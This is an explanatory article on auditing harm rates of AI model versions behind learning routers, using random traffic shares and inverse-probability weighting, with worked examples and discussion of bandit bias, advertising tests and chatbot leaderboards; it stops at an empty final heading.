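# Random Traffic Shares for Unbiased Audits of AI Systems Under Adaptive Routing

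## A deployed system with several model versions, a learning router and an auditor

A random traffic share is the fraction of requests to an AI service that the provider sends to a randomly chosen model. For all other requests, software called a router picks the model, and some routers learn from experience which model works best. An auditor who wants to know how often each model gives harmful replies can use the random share to correct for the router's preferences, which would otherwise distort the figures. The idea comes from the statistics of experiments. In *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, Liang and Bojinov (2024) proposed one such scheme, the Mixture Adaptive Design, for companies that test product changes on their customers.

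A version is any model or configuration to which the service can send a request; statisticians would call it an arm or a treatment. Versions differ in price, speed and ability, so a provider can save money by keeping the expensive ones for hard requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes such a system, with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones and a router that chooses between them. Users on the Free and Student plans of Copilot, a coding assistant, can only use automatic model selection, according to GitHub's *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026).

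### One cycle of a learning router

Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, describe a router for production use in enough detail to follow a single request through it.

1. **Request.** The router turns the incoming text into a list of 424 numbers. Forty of them record surface features such as length and formatting, and a small language model supplies the other 384 as a summary of the meaning.
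2. **Choice.** For each version the router predicts the reward that the version would earn on this request, and adds a bonus that is large when the version has handled few similar requests. The highest total wins. In symbols, version a scores x·θ_a + α√(xᵀA_a⁻¹x), where x is the list of numbers, θ_a holds the weights learned for version a, A_a accumulates the requests on which the router has already seen version a's result, and α sets the size of the bonus.
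3. **Feedback.** The chosen version replies, and the router receives one number as its reward. With the default weights this is a quality score between 0 and 1, minus 0.4 times the cost, minus 0.3 times the delay (both on a scale from 0 to 1), minus penalties for failures such as malformed output. The quality score can come from an automatic check, from another model acting as judge, or from the user.
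4. **Update.** The router revises θ_a and A_a for the version it chose and leaves the others as they were. The next request goes through a slightly different router.

The update covers one version because the router has no information about the rest. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, design their method for a deployed router that receives quality and cost data only for the model it called. The term "bandit" refers to slot machines, where a gambler finds out only what the chosen machine pays. Often the router lacks even this feedback. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, observe that users mostly do not rate replies, and give their router a budget of ratings far smaller than the number of requests.

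A bandit algorithm increasingly chooses options that have produced high rewards while still trying others. OrcaRouter's scoring rule belongs to the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) family, which favours the option with the highest value that is still plausible given the evidence. Thompson sampling randomly draws one plausible value for each option and picks the option with the largest draw. A simpler rule picks an option at random with a small fixed probability and otherwise picks the current favourite. All of these rules are designed to keep regret low. Regret is the expected reward of the best version for each request minus that of the version chosen, summed over all requests. If the reward represents what users get out of the service, regret measures how much users lose when their requests go to a worse version.

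The algorithms differ in the routing probability, the chance, set before the choice is made, that a given request goes to a given version. Under UCB, this probability is 0 or 1 once the request and the past record are known, barring ties. Under Thompson sampling, it lies between 0 and 1 and changes as evidence comes in. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, study a router that also chooses at random, and their analysis assumes that no model's probability falls below some minimum. They note that mixing in a uniform draw ensures this. Their goal is better routing, but the method is much the same as the auditor's random share.

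A router with low regret collects little data on inferior models. Liang and Bojinov explain that an algorithm with the best possible long-run regret sends inferior options a share of traffic on the order of log(T)/T after T requests, which is close to zero when T is large. In practice, how concentrated the traffic becomes depends on the algorithm. Bao and colleagues trained several variants on a pool of ten models and tested each on 8,400 benchmark prompts. The Thompson sampling variant used about two of the ten models and sent 72.8% of the prompts to a single one, whereas the plain UCB variant used all ten and sent none more than 15.5%. A router with no information about individual requests sent every prompt to one model.

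OrcaRouter can also run in a frozen mode, in which the weights stay fixed, the bonus is switched off, and the router always picks the version with the highest predicted reward. In its continued-update mode, it runs the whole cycle. The copy that Bao and colleagues entered on a public leaderboard in May 2026 ran frozen. The router of Wei, Yang and colleagues also makes fixed choices in service, after learning in a simulation. A frozen router creates only part of the auditor's problem, because it still gives the versions different kinds of requests but does so by a fixed rule that the auditor could in principle obtain and examine. A router that keeps learning creates the full problem, because it changes its rule in response to the replies the auditor is trying to assess, and a version with a few unlucky early results may then get little further traffic on which to recover.

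### What providers disclose about live learning

Among large providers, OpenAI has described a learning router most plainly. It wrote in 2025 that the GPT-5 router is "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switch models, how often they prefer one response to another, and measured correctness. The company has since pulled back from automatic routing. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users in December 2025 and made it optional on paid plans the following March. As of autumn 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying users choose the model and the amount of thinking themselves, with an automatic setting for business customers.

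Other companies learn from live traffic in batches. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a router in July 2026 after training it on more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the reward. The company infers satisfaction from the user's next message, counting a move to a new task as approval of the reply and a correction as disapproval. O'Keefe and Volkov report in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* that production traffic has further improved the router since the launch, but that continuous updating is still a goal.

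LiteLLM's *Adaptive Router*, a beta feature of an open-source program that passes requests to many providers' models, updates continuously. It sorts requests into seven types and keeps a separate quality estimate for each model on each type. After roughly the first ten requests per model, live results take over from the operator's initial ranking. A user who writes "thanks!" at the end of a conversation changes the estimate. The program finds such signals by matching text patterns, with a bias towards English, so it may well miss thanks written in other languages, such as Finnish.

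GitHub and Microsoft describe routers closer to a frozen one. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes training data in which a weaker and a stronger model answer the same query and both replies are scored, whereas a live bandit gets a score only for the model it chose. GitHub's routing still varies with current conditions because the system also tracks each model's availability, speed and error rate. Microsoft trains its router on a prepared set of several hundred thousand examples, and each response includes the name of the model that handled the request.

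On this evidence, routers that update after every reply seem less common in large commercial services than in research papers, though public descriptions aren't detailed enough to be sure. Batch retraining reduces the auditor's problem but doesn't remove it. If a company retrains its router every month on what users liked, the router stays fixed between updates, but this month's routing still depends on last month's replies.

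### Potential outcomes and the harm rate

An audit needs a standard of harm, by which a reviewer or a classifier marks each reply as harmful or not. Given such a standard, let Y_i(v) equal 1 if version v's reply to request i would count as harmful, and 0 if it would not. With two versions, A and B, every request has two such values, Y_i(A) and Y_i(B). Statisticians call them potential outcomes. The service reveals one of them and the other stays unknown. If W_i is 1 when request i goes to B and 0 when it goes to A, the auditor can observe only

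Y_i = W_i · Y_i(B) + (1 − W_i) · Y_i(A).

The harm rate of a version is the average of its potential outcomes over all N requests, including those it never handled:

h(v) = (1/N) · Σ Y_i(v).

The difference h(B) − h(A) compares the two versions on the same requests, and Liang and Bojinov call this kind of difference the average treatment effect. To give these quantities a clear meaning, they assume that the outcome of one request does not depend on where other requests went, and that a version stays the same each time it is used. Conversations can violate the first assumption, because an earlier reply becomes part of the next prompt. Language models also pick words partly at random, so they might answer the same request harmlessly on one attempt and harmfully on the next. The definition therefore treats the reply that each version would have given on that occasion as fixed in advance.

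### A running example

Suppose a service with two model versions receives 1,000,000 requests. Ninety per cent are ordinary and ten per cent are sensitive, for instance because they concern self-harm or medication. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 80% | 74% |
| Harm rate on 900,000 ordinary requests | 0.1% | 0.5% |
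| Harm rate on 100,000 sensitive requests | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| Harm rate on all requests | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Harmful replies if the version handled everything | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Each overall rate is a weighted average, which for B is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1.0%. Sensitive requests make up a tenth of the traffic but account for 55% of either version's harmful replies, so any shift in which version receives them matters a good deal. Real services route on this distinction. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which conversations on sensitive and emotional topics could switch to a different model from one message to the next (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

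The router in the example learns from satisfaction, and it sends B almost no requests because B's satisfaction rate is six percentage points lower. Lai and Robbins (1985) proved a minimum for the number of trials that a consistently good bandit algorithm must give an inferior option in the long run. With satisfaction rates of 80% and 74%, and a router that ignores the content of requests, this minimum is about 1,300 requests in a million.

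The router does not use harm as a signal when it learns. Here the more satisfying version also happens to be the less harmful one, but this is not guaranteed in a real service, because someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them may be satisfied.

### Three audit questions

The harm rate among the replies users actually received is the average of the observed outcomes Y_i, so estimating it involves no unknown potential outcomes. The auditor draws a random sample from the log of served replies and has each one judged. With A handling almost all traffic, the rate is about 0.2%. A sample of 50,000 replies would contain roughly 100 harmful ones and estimate the rate to within about 0.04 percentage points at 95% confidence. The provider doesn't need to route anything at random, but the sample must be random, because complaints or flagged conversations wouldn't represent all served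 replies.

*How does one version behave on all traffic?* B's true rate of harmful replies on all traffic is 1.0%, although B has replied to almost nobody. This rate matters because B may later serve more users. Microsoft's *Model router* describes automatic failover, in which requests move to the next most suitable model when one has trouble, and OpenAI may continue a conversation on another model when a user reaches a limit. If A broke down for a day and B took over, the rate of harmful replies would rise fivefold, and an auditor who had sampled only served replies the day before would have had no warning.

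Version B's harm rate is higher than A's by h(B) − h(A), or 0.8 percentage points, which amounts to 8,000 more harmful replies per million requests. A provider needs this figure when it decides whether to retire a version or make it the default. Even if every served reply is judged correctly, simple averages may reflect the routing as well as the versions, because the router may have given A and B different requests. To compare the versions or to learn B's own harm rate, the auditor needs B's replies to requests that the router would have sent to A, which a random traffic share provides.

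## How learned routing distorts a simple average

The obvious estimate of B's harm rate is its raw rate, which is the number of harmful replies B gave divided by its total number of replies. Unless some traffic is assigned at random, the raw rate can be wrong because of which requests B received, because B's early results determined how many more it received, or because most of its requests arrived at an unrepresentative time.

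### Selection by request

A router that reads requests may learn that B satisfies users with ordinary questions and disappoints users with sensitive ones. It then sends B only ordinary requests. In the running example, B's raw harm rate becomes 0.5%, half the true rate of 1.0%. If the router sent B only sensitive requests instead, the raw rate would be 5.5%.

The same routing pattern can reverse a comparison. Suppose the router sends B 800,000 of the 900,000 ordinary requests, and sends A the other 100,000 along with all the sensitive requests.

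| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests handled | 100,000 | 800,000 |
| Sensitive requests handled | 100,000 | 0 |
| Harmful replies | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Raw harm rate | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| True harm rate on all requests | 0.2% | 1.0% |

B looks slightly safer than A, although B is five times as likely to reply harmfully to either type of request. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Ten times as much traffic would give the same two raw rates and make them look more precise.

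An auditor who can tell sensitive requests from ordinary ones can improve on the simple average by calculating a rate for each type and weighting the two by their shares of all traffic. For A this recovers the true 0.2%. For B it fails, because B answered no sensitive requests and so the log has no sensitive-request rate to weight. The auditor may also not know which categories to use. OrcaRouter routes each request using 424 numbers, and two requests that a reviewer would put in the same category may have quite different numbers.

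Selection can enter again when the auditor decides which replies to check. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), Ao, Chen and colleagues study a setting where a language model scores every case cheaply and human experts review only some, often those with doubtful scores. They prove that a plain average of the reviewed cases can converge to a wrong value even as the number of reviews grows without limit.

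### Stopping after bad luck

A router that learns can distort the average even when all requests are alike. For example, suppose a version has a true success rate of 0.5, and the router tries it once, then again only if the first attempt succeeded.

| Results | Probability | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 1 |

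The expected sample average is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375. If every failure is a harm, the expected measured harm rate is 0.625, although the true rate is 0.5.

The individual trials are fair, and over many repetitions the version averages 0.75 successes in 1.5 attempts, a success rate of exactly half. But the auditor sees one history and takes the average within it. The version gets another trial only if the first succeeds, so a first failure leaves the average at zero with no chance to recover, while a first success is followed by a trial that may pull the average down.

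Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens widely. Their theorem needs two conditions. If the algorithm would pick an option given its average so far, it must also pick that option if the average were higher and all else were equal. And when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's past results must not affect which of the others it picks. Then the expected sample average of every option is at or below its true mean, and equals it only if the number of times the algorithm picks the option doesn't depend on the option's own results. Thompson sampling and common forms of UCB meet both conditions.

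Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the error. If N is the number of trials an option receives, then

bias = −Cov(sample average, N) / E[N].

When high averages go with many trials, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. In the two-trial example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125, which equals 0.375 − 0.5.

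The better option can have the larger error. Nie and colleagues work out a case in which each option gets one trial and whichever did better gets a third trial, with ties going to the first option. With the satisfaction rates of the running example, 80% for A and 74% for B, A's expected average under their formulas is 5.9 percentage points too low and B's is 1.9 points too low.

These samples are tiny, and the bias usually shrinks as data accumulate. Nie and colleagues simulated two options with true means of 1.0 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After eight rounds, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.29, depending on the algorithm. With an algorithm that picked at random in a tenth of rounds, the bias practically vanished in long runs. With a purely greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the highest average so far, it was still −0.2 after 1,000 rounds because the algorithm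 never returned to options it had abandoned. In a service with millions of requests, early bad luck matters most for versions that the router has almost stopped using. But selection by request can distort the figures for any version, however much traffic it gets.

In a harm audit, the direction of the error depends on how harm relates to the router's reward. The formula also works for harm marks if N still counts trials and the sample average is the measured harm rate. If harmful replies annoy users, a run of them cuts the version's traffic, and the measured harm rate is too high on average. If users are pleased to get dangerous instructions, harmful replies bring the version more traffic, and the measured rate is too low. In the two-trial example, if every success were a harmful reply that pleased the user, the expected measured rate would be 0.375 instead of 0.5. If harm is unrelated to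 reward, this source of bias disappears.

### When the average comes out too high

Nie and colleagues' theorem applies when both the option and the time are fixed in advance. Shin and colleagues object that the earlier paper's title misleads practitioners, who often look at the data before deciding when to stop and which option to report. Making either decision this way can raise the average.

Stopping early is the simpler case. Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of B's replies, stops at the first harmful one, and reports a harm rate of one divided by the number of replies read. For a true rate μ, the expected report is μ·ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ). B's true rate is 1.0%, so the expected report is about 4.7%. A more careful auditor might sample A and B in turn and stop once B looks clearly worse. Shin and colleagues simulated a procedure of this kind 10,000 times under each of two conditions.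 In both conditions, the average was too high for the option that triggered the stop and too low for the other. An audit that ends this way would tend to overstate B's harm and understate A's.

Choosing which version to report has a similar effect. Of ten versions, the one with the highest measured satisfaction probably owes part of its lead to luck, so its average tends to be too high. Likewise, the version with the lowest measured harm probably looks safer than it is.

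When the algorithm decides what to sample, when to stop and which option to report, these decisions bias the average in different directions. Shin and colleagues showed that for one such algorithm, lil'UCB, the average of the reported option is always biased upwards. lil'UCB searches for the best option and stops once one option has received far more trials than the rest. They left open whether other algorithms for finding the best option do the same.

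### Drift

Both papers assume that each option's results come from a fixed distribution. Real traffic changes, so a version's harm rate can rise even when the version stays the same, for example because users discover a new way around its safeguards.

Suppose B's harm rate is 0.5% over the first 500,000 requests and 1.5% over the next 500,000, an average of 1.0%. The router sends B 9,000 requests from the first half and only 1,000 from the second. B produces 45 harmful replies in the first half and 15 in the second, so its raw rate is 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. This is well below the 1.0% average and less than half the current rate of 1.5%.

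The target harm rate h(v) averages over all requests, so it allows for drift. *Design-Based Inference for Multi-arm Bandits* (Ham, Bojinov and colleagues, 2023) defines its target in the same way. A plain average misses this target whenever a version's share of traffic changes along with its harm rate. Even a plain average of replies from a random share would be wrong if that share shrank over time as the harm rate changed, which is one reason to use inverse-probability weighting.

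The mix of requests can change substantially in a year or two. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the language of prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. Russian prompts grew from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and non-English prompts as a whole rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is less safe in Russian than in English would have become more harmful on this traffic even if the model itself had not changed.

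### Why the usual intervals fail

A standard 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average to 1.96 above it. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations has a bell-shaped distribution around the true value. Learned routing can shift the centre of this distribution through the biases described above. It can also distort the shape, because the number of observations depends on their values. A version that starts badly ends up with few observations and a low average, while one that starts well ends up with many and an average near the true value. Over many repetitions, the averages can form a lopsided distribution with a long tail on the low side.

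Collecting more data doesn't always restore the bell shape. Some versions of the central limit theorem cover data in which each step depends on the past, but they require the variability of the process to settle to a predictable level. For a simple average, the number of observations must therefore become predictable. It may not when two versions are equally good, because early luck might lead Thompson sampling to give one of them most of the traffic in one run and little in the next. Dimakopoulou, Ren and Zhou, in *Online Multi-Armed Bandits with Adaptive Inference*, cite work by Kalvit and Zeevi showing that Thompson sampling divides its trials much less evenly than UCB does when options are nearly equal in quality. In that case, averages from UCB data are less biased and closer to normal than those from Thompson sampling. With either algorithm's log, the textbook formula may still give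 intervals that contain the true harm rate less often than the stated 95%.

### Advertising tests that reach different people

Online advertising has had a version of this problem for years. A company that wants to compare two adverts can run an A/B test on a platform such as Meta's. The platform randomly divides the audience into people eligible for advert A and people eligible for advert B. Within each group, an algorithm decides who sees the advert, partly by predicting who will respond to it. As a result, the two adverts reach different mixes of people, which marketing researchers call divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2024) examine this effect in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*.

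Braun and Schwartz give the example of a landscaper who tests an advert about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The algorithm shows the water advert to people who often comment on nature posts. If that advert wins, the landscaper can't tell whether its message worked better or whether nature lovers would have responded well to any of the firm's adverts. The platform reports only totals for broad groups such as age and gender, so the landscaper can't correct for the difference in audiences. Braun and Schwartz show that this difference can distort the size of the measured effect and even reverse its sign, as in the table above, where B looked safer than A.

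Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured how common the problem is in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. All but one of them worked for Meta at least part-time, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise a person for ad targeting. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Their benchmark was 3,204 "Lift" tests, which compare showing an advert with not showing it. In these tests, the platform runs the same selection process for both groups, then withholds the advert from one of them. Only 0.16% of differences passed the threshold. These figures measure differences between audiences, and the effect on the tests'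 results could be larger or smaller.

Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as intentional and often useful, because an advertiser who will keep using the algorithm wants to know how advert and algorithm perform together. An auditor who asks how much harm users actually received is in a similar position. The result becomes misleading when someone attributes it to the advert alone. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz say their concern is with people who present such tests as balanced experiments.

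The two teams disagree about how far an experimenter can avoid the problem. Braun and Schwartz argue that nobody can switch off the platform's relevance predictions during a test. Burtch and colleagues found no detectable imbalance when both adverts had identical budget, bidding, targeting and placement settings, but only three tests in their main sample met all the criteria, and a search over two years found 17 more. They do not claim that identical settings remove the problem entirely. Researchers have begun to follow the advice anyway. The field experiment in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) split its budget evenly, launched all its adverts at once, and spent enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area.

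To audit AI versions, a provider has to choose at random which version answers. If it randomly picks the users who can get version B but lets the router decide when to use it, B's replies are still a selected sample.

### Unequal sampling in chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, shows visitors replies from two anonymous models and asks which is better. It scores the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, a company with models in the ranking, analysed about 2 million of these comparisons involving 243 models. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for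 the company Reka was 3.3%.

In their reply, Arena's organisers said they deliberately show the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. The May 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gives a model a sampling weight of 5 until it has 3,000 votes, then a weight of 3 if it ranks in the top ten and 1 otherwise. Past votes therefore affect future traffic, much as they do with a learning router, although the published weights depend on the model and not on the prompt.

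A Bradley–Terry score can be right even if some pairs of models meet more often than others, though a model with fewer battles gets a less precise score. The score is more likely to be wrong when the mix of prompts changes and some models stop taking part. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from the battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with the main type of task changing halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the ranking of all four. The simulation shows that this error is possible, but it doesn't measure how large the error was in the real ranking.

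The sharpest dispute was over letting companies choose which scores to publish after seeing the results. The rules allowed a company to test many variants and publish only the best, and Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. To show the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The organisers answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. They were right, but a company benefits from that noise when it publishes only the higher score. With margins of about 21 points either way, publishing the better of two identical copies would raise the published score by about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would raise it by about 22.

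More votes reduce the noise and therefore the gain. The organisers estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new votes come in. They rejected the much larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation, which assumed a spread in quality between variants. Under the May 2025 policy, if a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, the published score stays "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 fresh votes.

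## The Mixture Adaptive Design and why its estimates are unbiased

The Mixture Adaptive Design (MAD) adds a random share to whatever router a provider already uses. Request t has a chance δ_t of becoming a forced request, which goes to one of the K versions with equal probability. Otherwise the router chooses as usual. If the router alone would send the request to version v with probability p_t^A(v), the routing probability under MAD is

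p_t(v) = δ_t/K + (1 − δ_t) · p_t^A(v).

The first term, δ_t/K, is the floor below which no version's routing probability can fall, however badly that version has scored. Liang and Bojinov designed the rule to work with nearly any bandit algorithm. The provider sets the values of δ_t in advance, and they may shrink towards zero as requests accumulate. The auditor then corrects for the routing with inverse-probability weighting (IPW), which counts each observation 1/p times, where p was the probability of observing it.

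### One request, from choice to weight

Suppose the service in the running example has a UCB router and uses δ_t = t^−0.24, a schedule that Liang and Bojinov suggest for companies that prioritize low regret. By the millionth request, δ_t has fallen to 3.6%, so the floor is 1.8%.

1. The provider calculates the routing probabilities. The UCB router has picked A, so p^A is 1 for A and 0 for B. Under MAD, B gets 1.8% and A gets 1.8% + 96.4% = 98.2%.
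2. The system draws a version at random with these probabilities.
3. The provider logs the version drawn and the probability it had.
4. The version replies. The router receives its reward and updates, and the auditor judges whether the reply was harmful.
5. The auditor weights the reply by one divided by the logged probability. A reply from A counts 1.02 times and a reply from B counts 55 times.

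UCB is deterministic, so without the random share B would have a probability of zero here, and the auditor could not divide by it.

The weight does not depend on whether the request was forced. A reply from A counts 1.02 times either way, because A's total chance of getting the request was 98.2%. Calculating this total can take extra work, since some routing methods, such as Thompson sampling, produce a choice without its probability. An auditor who can't obtain the probability could use the forced requests alone and weight each one by K/δ_t. That estimate is also unbiased, but it discards every reply where the router chose the version itself.

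### The estimator and the proof

Let Z_i(v) equal 1 if version v handled request i, and 0 if another version did. The IPW estimate of v's harm rate is

ĥ(v) = (1/N) · Σ Z_i(v) · Y_i / p_i(v).

The estimator ĥ(v) divides its sum by N, the total number of requests, rather than by the number that version v handled. The estimated difference between the two versions is ĥ(B) − ĥ(A). Ham and colleagues use these same estimators for the average reward of one option and the difference between two.

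To see why the estimate is unbiased, consider the moment just before the draw for request i. The earlier requests, replies and updates have already happened, so p_i(v) is a known number. The potential outcome Y_i(v) is fixed too, although nobody knows it yet. Only the draw is random. With probability p_i(v), version v handles the request and the term in the sum is Y_i(v)/p_i(v). Otherwise the term is 0. Its expected value is therefore

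E[Z_i(v) · Y_i / p_i(v) | past] = p_i(v) · Y_i(v)/p_i(v) + (1 − p_i(v)) · 0 = Y_i(v).

Each term's expected value given the past is the same for every possible past, so it is also the term's overall expected value. Averaging these expected values over the N terms gives E[ĥ(v)] = h(v). The difference ĥ(B) − ĥ(A) is therefore an unbiased estimate of h(B) − h(A).

Earlier replies still affect the routing, but only through p_i(v), which cancels. The two-trial example from the previous section shows this. There, a version succeeded half the time and got a second trial only after a success, so its expected sample average was 0.375 instead of 0.5. Now suppose there are two versions and the second request has a random share of 20%. The chance of a second trial becomes 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure.

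| History | Probability | IPW estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then no trial or another failure | 0.475 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 0.025 | 5 |
| Success, then no trial or a failure | 0.275 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 0.225 | 1.056 |

The expected estimate is 0.025 × 5 + 0.275 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 1.056 = 0.5. Histories that begin with a success contribute 0.375, as they did to the plain average. The 0.125 missing from the plain average comes from the rare case in which the version fails, gets a second trial anyway and succeeds. This happens once in 40 runs on average, and the estimate is then 500%, which is impossible as a success rate. The estimator is unbiased because its estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions of the random draws, but a single estimate can be far from the truth.

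The proof requires only that p_i(v) be positive, however small. In *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, Li and Zhao (2026) prove the result for any number of options and any adaptive rule that gives each option a positive probability every time, even if some of these probabilities shrink towards zero. The proof fails if p_i(v) is exactly zero, because Y_i(v) can then never enter the sum.

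The logged probability must also be the true one. If B's logged probability were 5% throughout but its true probability were 4%, B's estimated harm rate would be a fifth too low on average, and more data would not remove this bias.

### Small probabilities and large weights

A low floor leaves the estimate unbiased but makes it more variable. In the running example, the weight of a reply from B grows as the random share shrinks.

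| Request number | Random share δ_t | B's probability if the router picks A | Weight of a reply from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 17% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 11% | 5.5% | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6% | 1.8% | 55 |

Suppose B would reply harmfully to the millionth request. B's term in the sum is 0 if A gets the request, which happens 98.2% of the time, and 55 if B gets it. The average over both cases is 1, which is correct, although no single draw produces a 1. When B gets the request, its reply adds 55 to the estimated number of harmful replies B would have given to all the traffic. The true number is 10,000. A harmful reply from B to the hundredth request would have added only 6.

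For a harmful reply, the variance of the term is (1 − p)/p. This is 1 when p is 50% and 54 at the end of the example. An auditor who checks the results continuously also needs the share to shrink more slowly than t^−1/4, and t^−0.24 only just meets this condition.

### When the router reads the request

Many routers choose based on the request, so B's probability varies between requests. Each logged probability must therefore be the one that applied to its request. Li and Zhao account for this by defining the past to include all earlier data plus the features of the current case.

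Suppose the random share stays at 10%, and the router sends every ordinary request to B and every sensitive one to A. B's probability of receiving a request is 5% + 90% = 95% for ordinary requests and 5% for sensitive ones. The expected numbers for B are as follows.

| | Ordinary | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Requests B handles | 855,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful replies from B | 4,275 | 275 |
| Weight | 1/0.95 | 1/0.05 |
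| Harmful replies after weighting | 4,500 | 5,500 |

B's weighted total is 10,000 in a million requests, which equals its true harm rate of 1.0%. Its raw rate is 4,550 in 860,000, or 0.53%. The same calculation for A turns a raw rate of 0.78% into the true 0.2%. A looks more harmful than B in the raw rates, but the weighted rates correctly rank B as more harmful.

The auditor did not have to sort the requests into ordinary and sensitive, or even know that this distinction mattered.

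The correction works only if the provider logs the routing probabilities for each request. B's routing probability averages 86% across all traffic. If the provider logged only this average, every reply from B would get the same weight, and the estimate would again be 0.53%.

### Fixed outcomes and random routing

The proof treats every potential outcome as fixed and only the routing as random. Statisticians call this the design-based view, and Ham and colleagues trace it to Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, who used it to analyse experiments in the early twentieth century. Analyses of bandit data more commonly treat people or requests as random draws from a very large population, often one whose distribution stays the same over time.

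Liang and Bojinov give two reasons for preferring the design-based view in online experiments. First, people who visit a website on a particular day aren't a random sample from any obvious population, and case studies at technology companies have found that heavy users behave differently from the rest. Second, a manager deciding whether to stop an experiment wants to know how it is affecting the people in it. Under the design-based view, the only probabilities that matter are the ones the provider's software used, so the auditor doesn't need a model of how users behave. But the result covers only the requests in the audit, and applying it to next month's traffic requires assuming that next month's requests will be similar.

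Drift causes no bias, because the proof doesn't require a constant harm rate. In the previous section's drift example, B gave 45 harmful replies in the first half of the traffic and 15 in the second, and its raw rate was 0.6%. If B's routing probability was 1.8% in the first half and 0.2% in the second, the 45 early harmful replies count as 45/0.018 = 2,500 and the 15 late ones as 15/0.002 = 7,500. The total is again 10,000 in a million, or 1.0%.

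A plain average over the forced requests would still be too low. With δ_t = t^−0.24, B receives about 14,100 of them in the first half and 9,800 in the second, which gives an average of about 0.91%.

Li and Zhao show in a simulation that methods built for identically distributed data can be biased when the mix of cases changes over time. Some of these methods reduce variance by giving less weight to observations with small routing probabilities. This causes little bias if the harm rate is constant, but if the rate drifts, the estimate gives too much weight to periods when the version had more traffic, much as the raw average does.

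An unbiased estimate of a past average can still be a poor guide to the present. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, note that a treatment can have a positive average effect over an experiment but a negative effect by the end. In the drift example, the average harm rate is 1.0% but the current rate is 1.5%. The auditor can apply the same weights to recent traffic alone, which also gives an unbiased estimate for that period but uses less data. With δ_t = t^−0.24 and a router that always picks A, the last 10,000 of the million requests would yield about 180 replies from B. At a harm rate of 1.5%, two or three of those replies would be harmful.

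Sahu and Wells prove that this tension is unavoidable. An experimenter has to keep sampling every option to keep estimates of current effects precise while conditions change, even if the same option is best throughout. A shrinking random share is therefore better for measuring average harm over a long period than for detecting a recent change.

### More versions and batched updates

With more than two versions, each gets an equal part of the random share, and the proof stays the same. With ten versions and the same schedule, the floor at the millionth request is 0.36%, and a reply from a version at the floor gets a weight of about 275.

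Providers that retrain their routers periodically can use a batched form of MAD. The system draws a version independently for each request, using routing probabilities that stay fixed until the batch is complete and the router updates. In Liang and Bojinov's definition, δ then depends on the batch number instead of the request number, so a provider that switches to batches and keeps the formula j^−0.24 would randomise far more traffic. If each batch holds 1,000 requests, the millionth request falls in batch 1,000, where the random share is 19% instead of 3.6%.

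Li and Zhao cover a more general case in which the probabilities can differ between requests in the same batch and the draws need not be independent. For example, a provider could pick exactly 50 of every 1,000 requests at random and send those to B. Each request then has a 5% chance of going to B, which is the probability to log.

### Earlier forms of the idea

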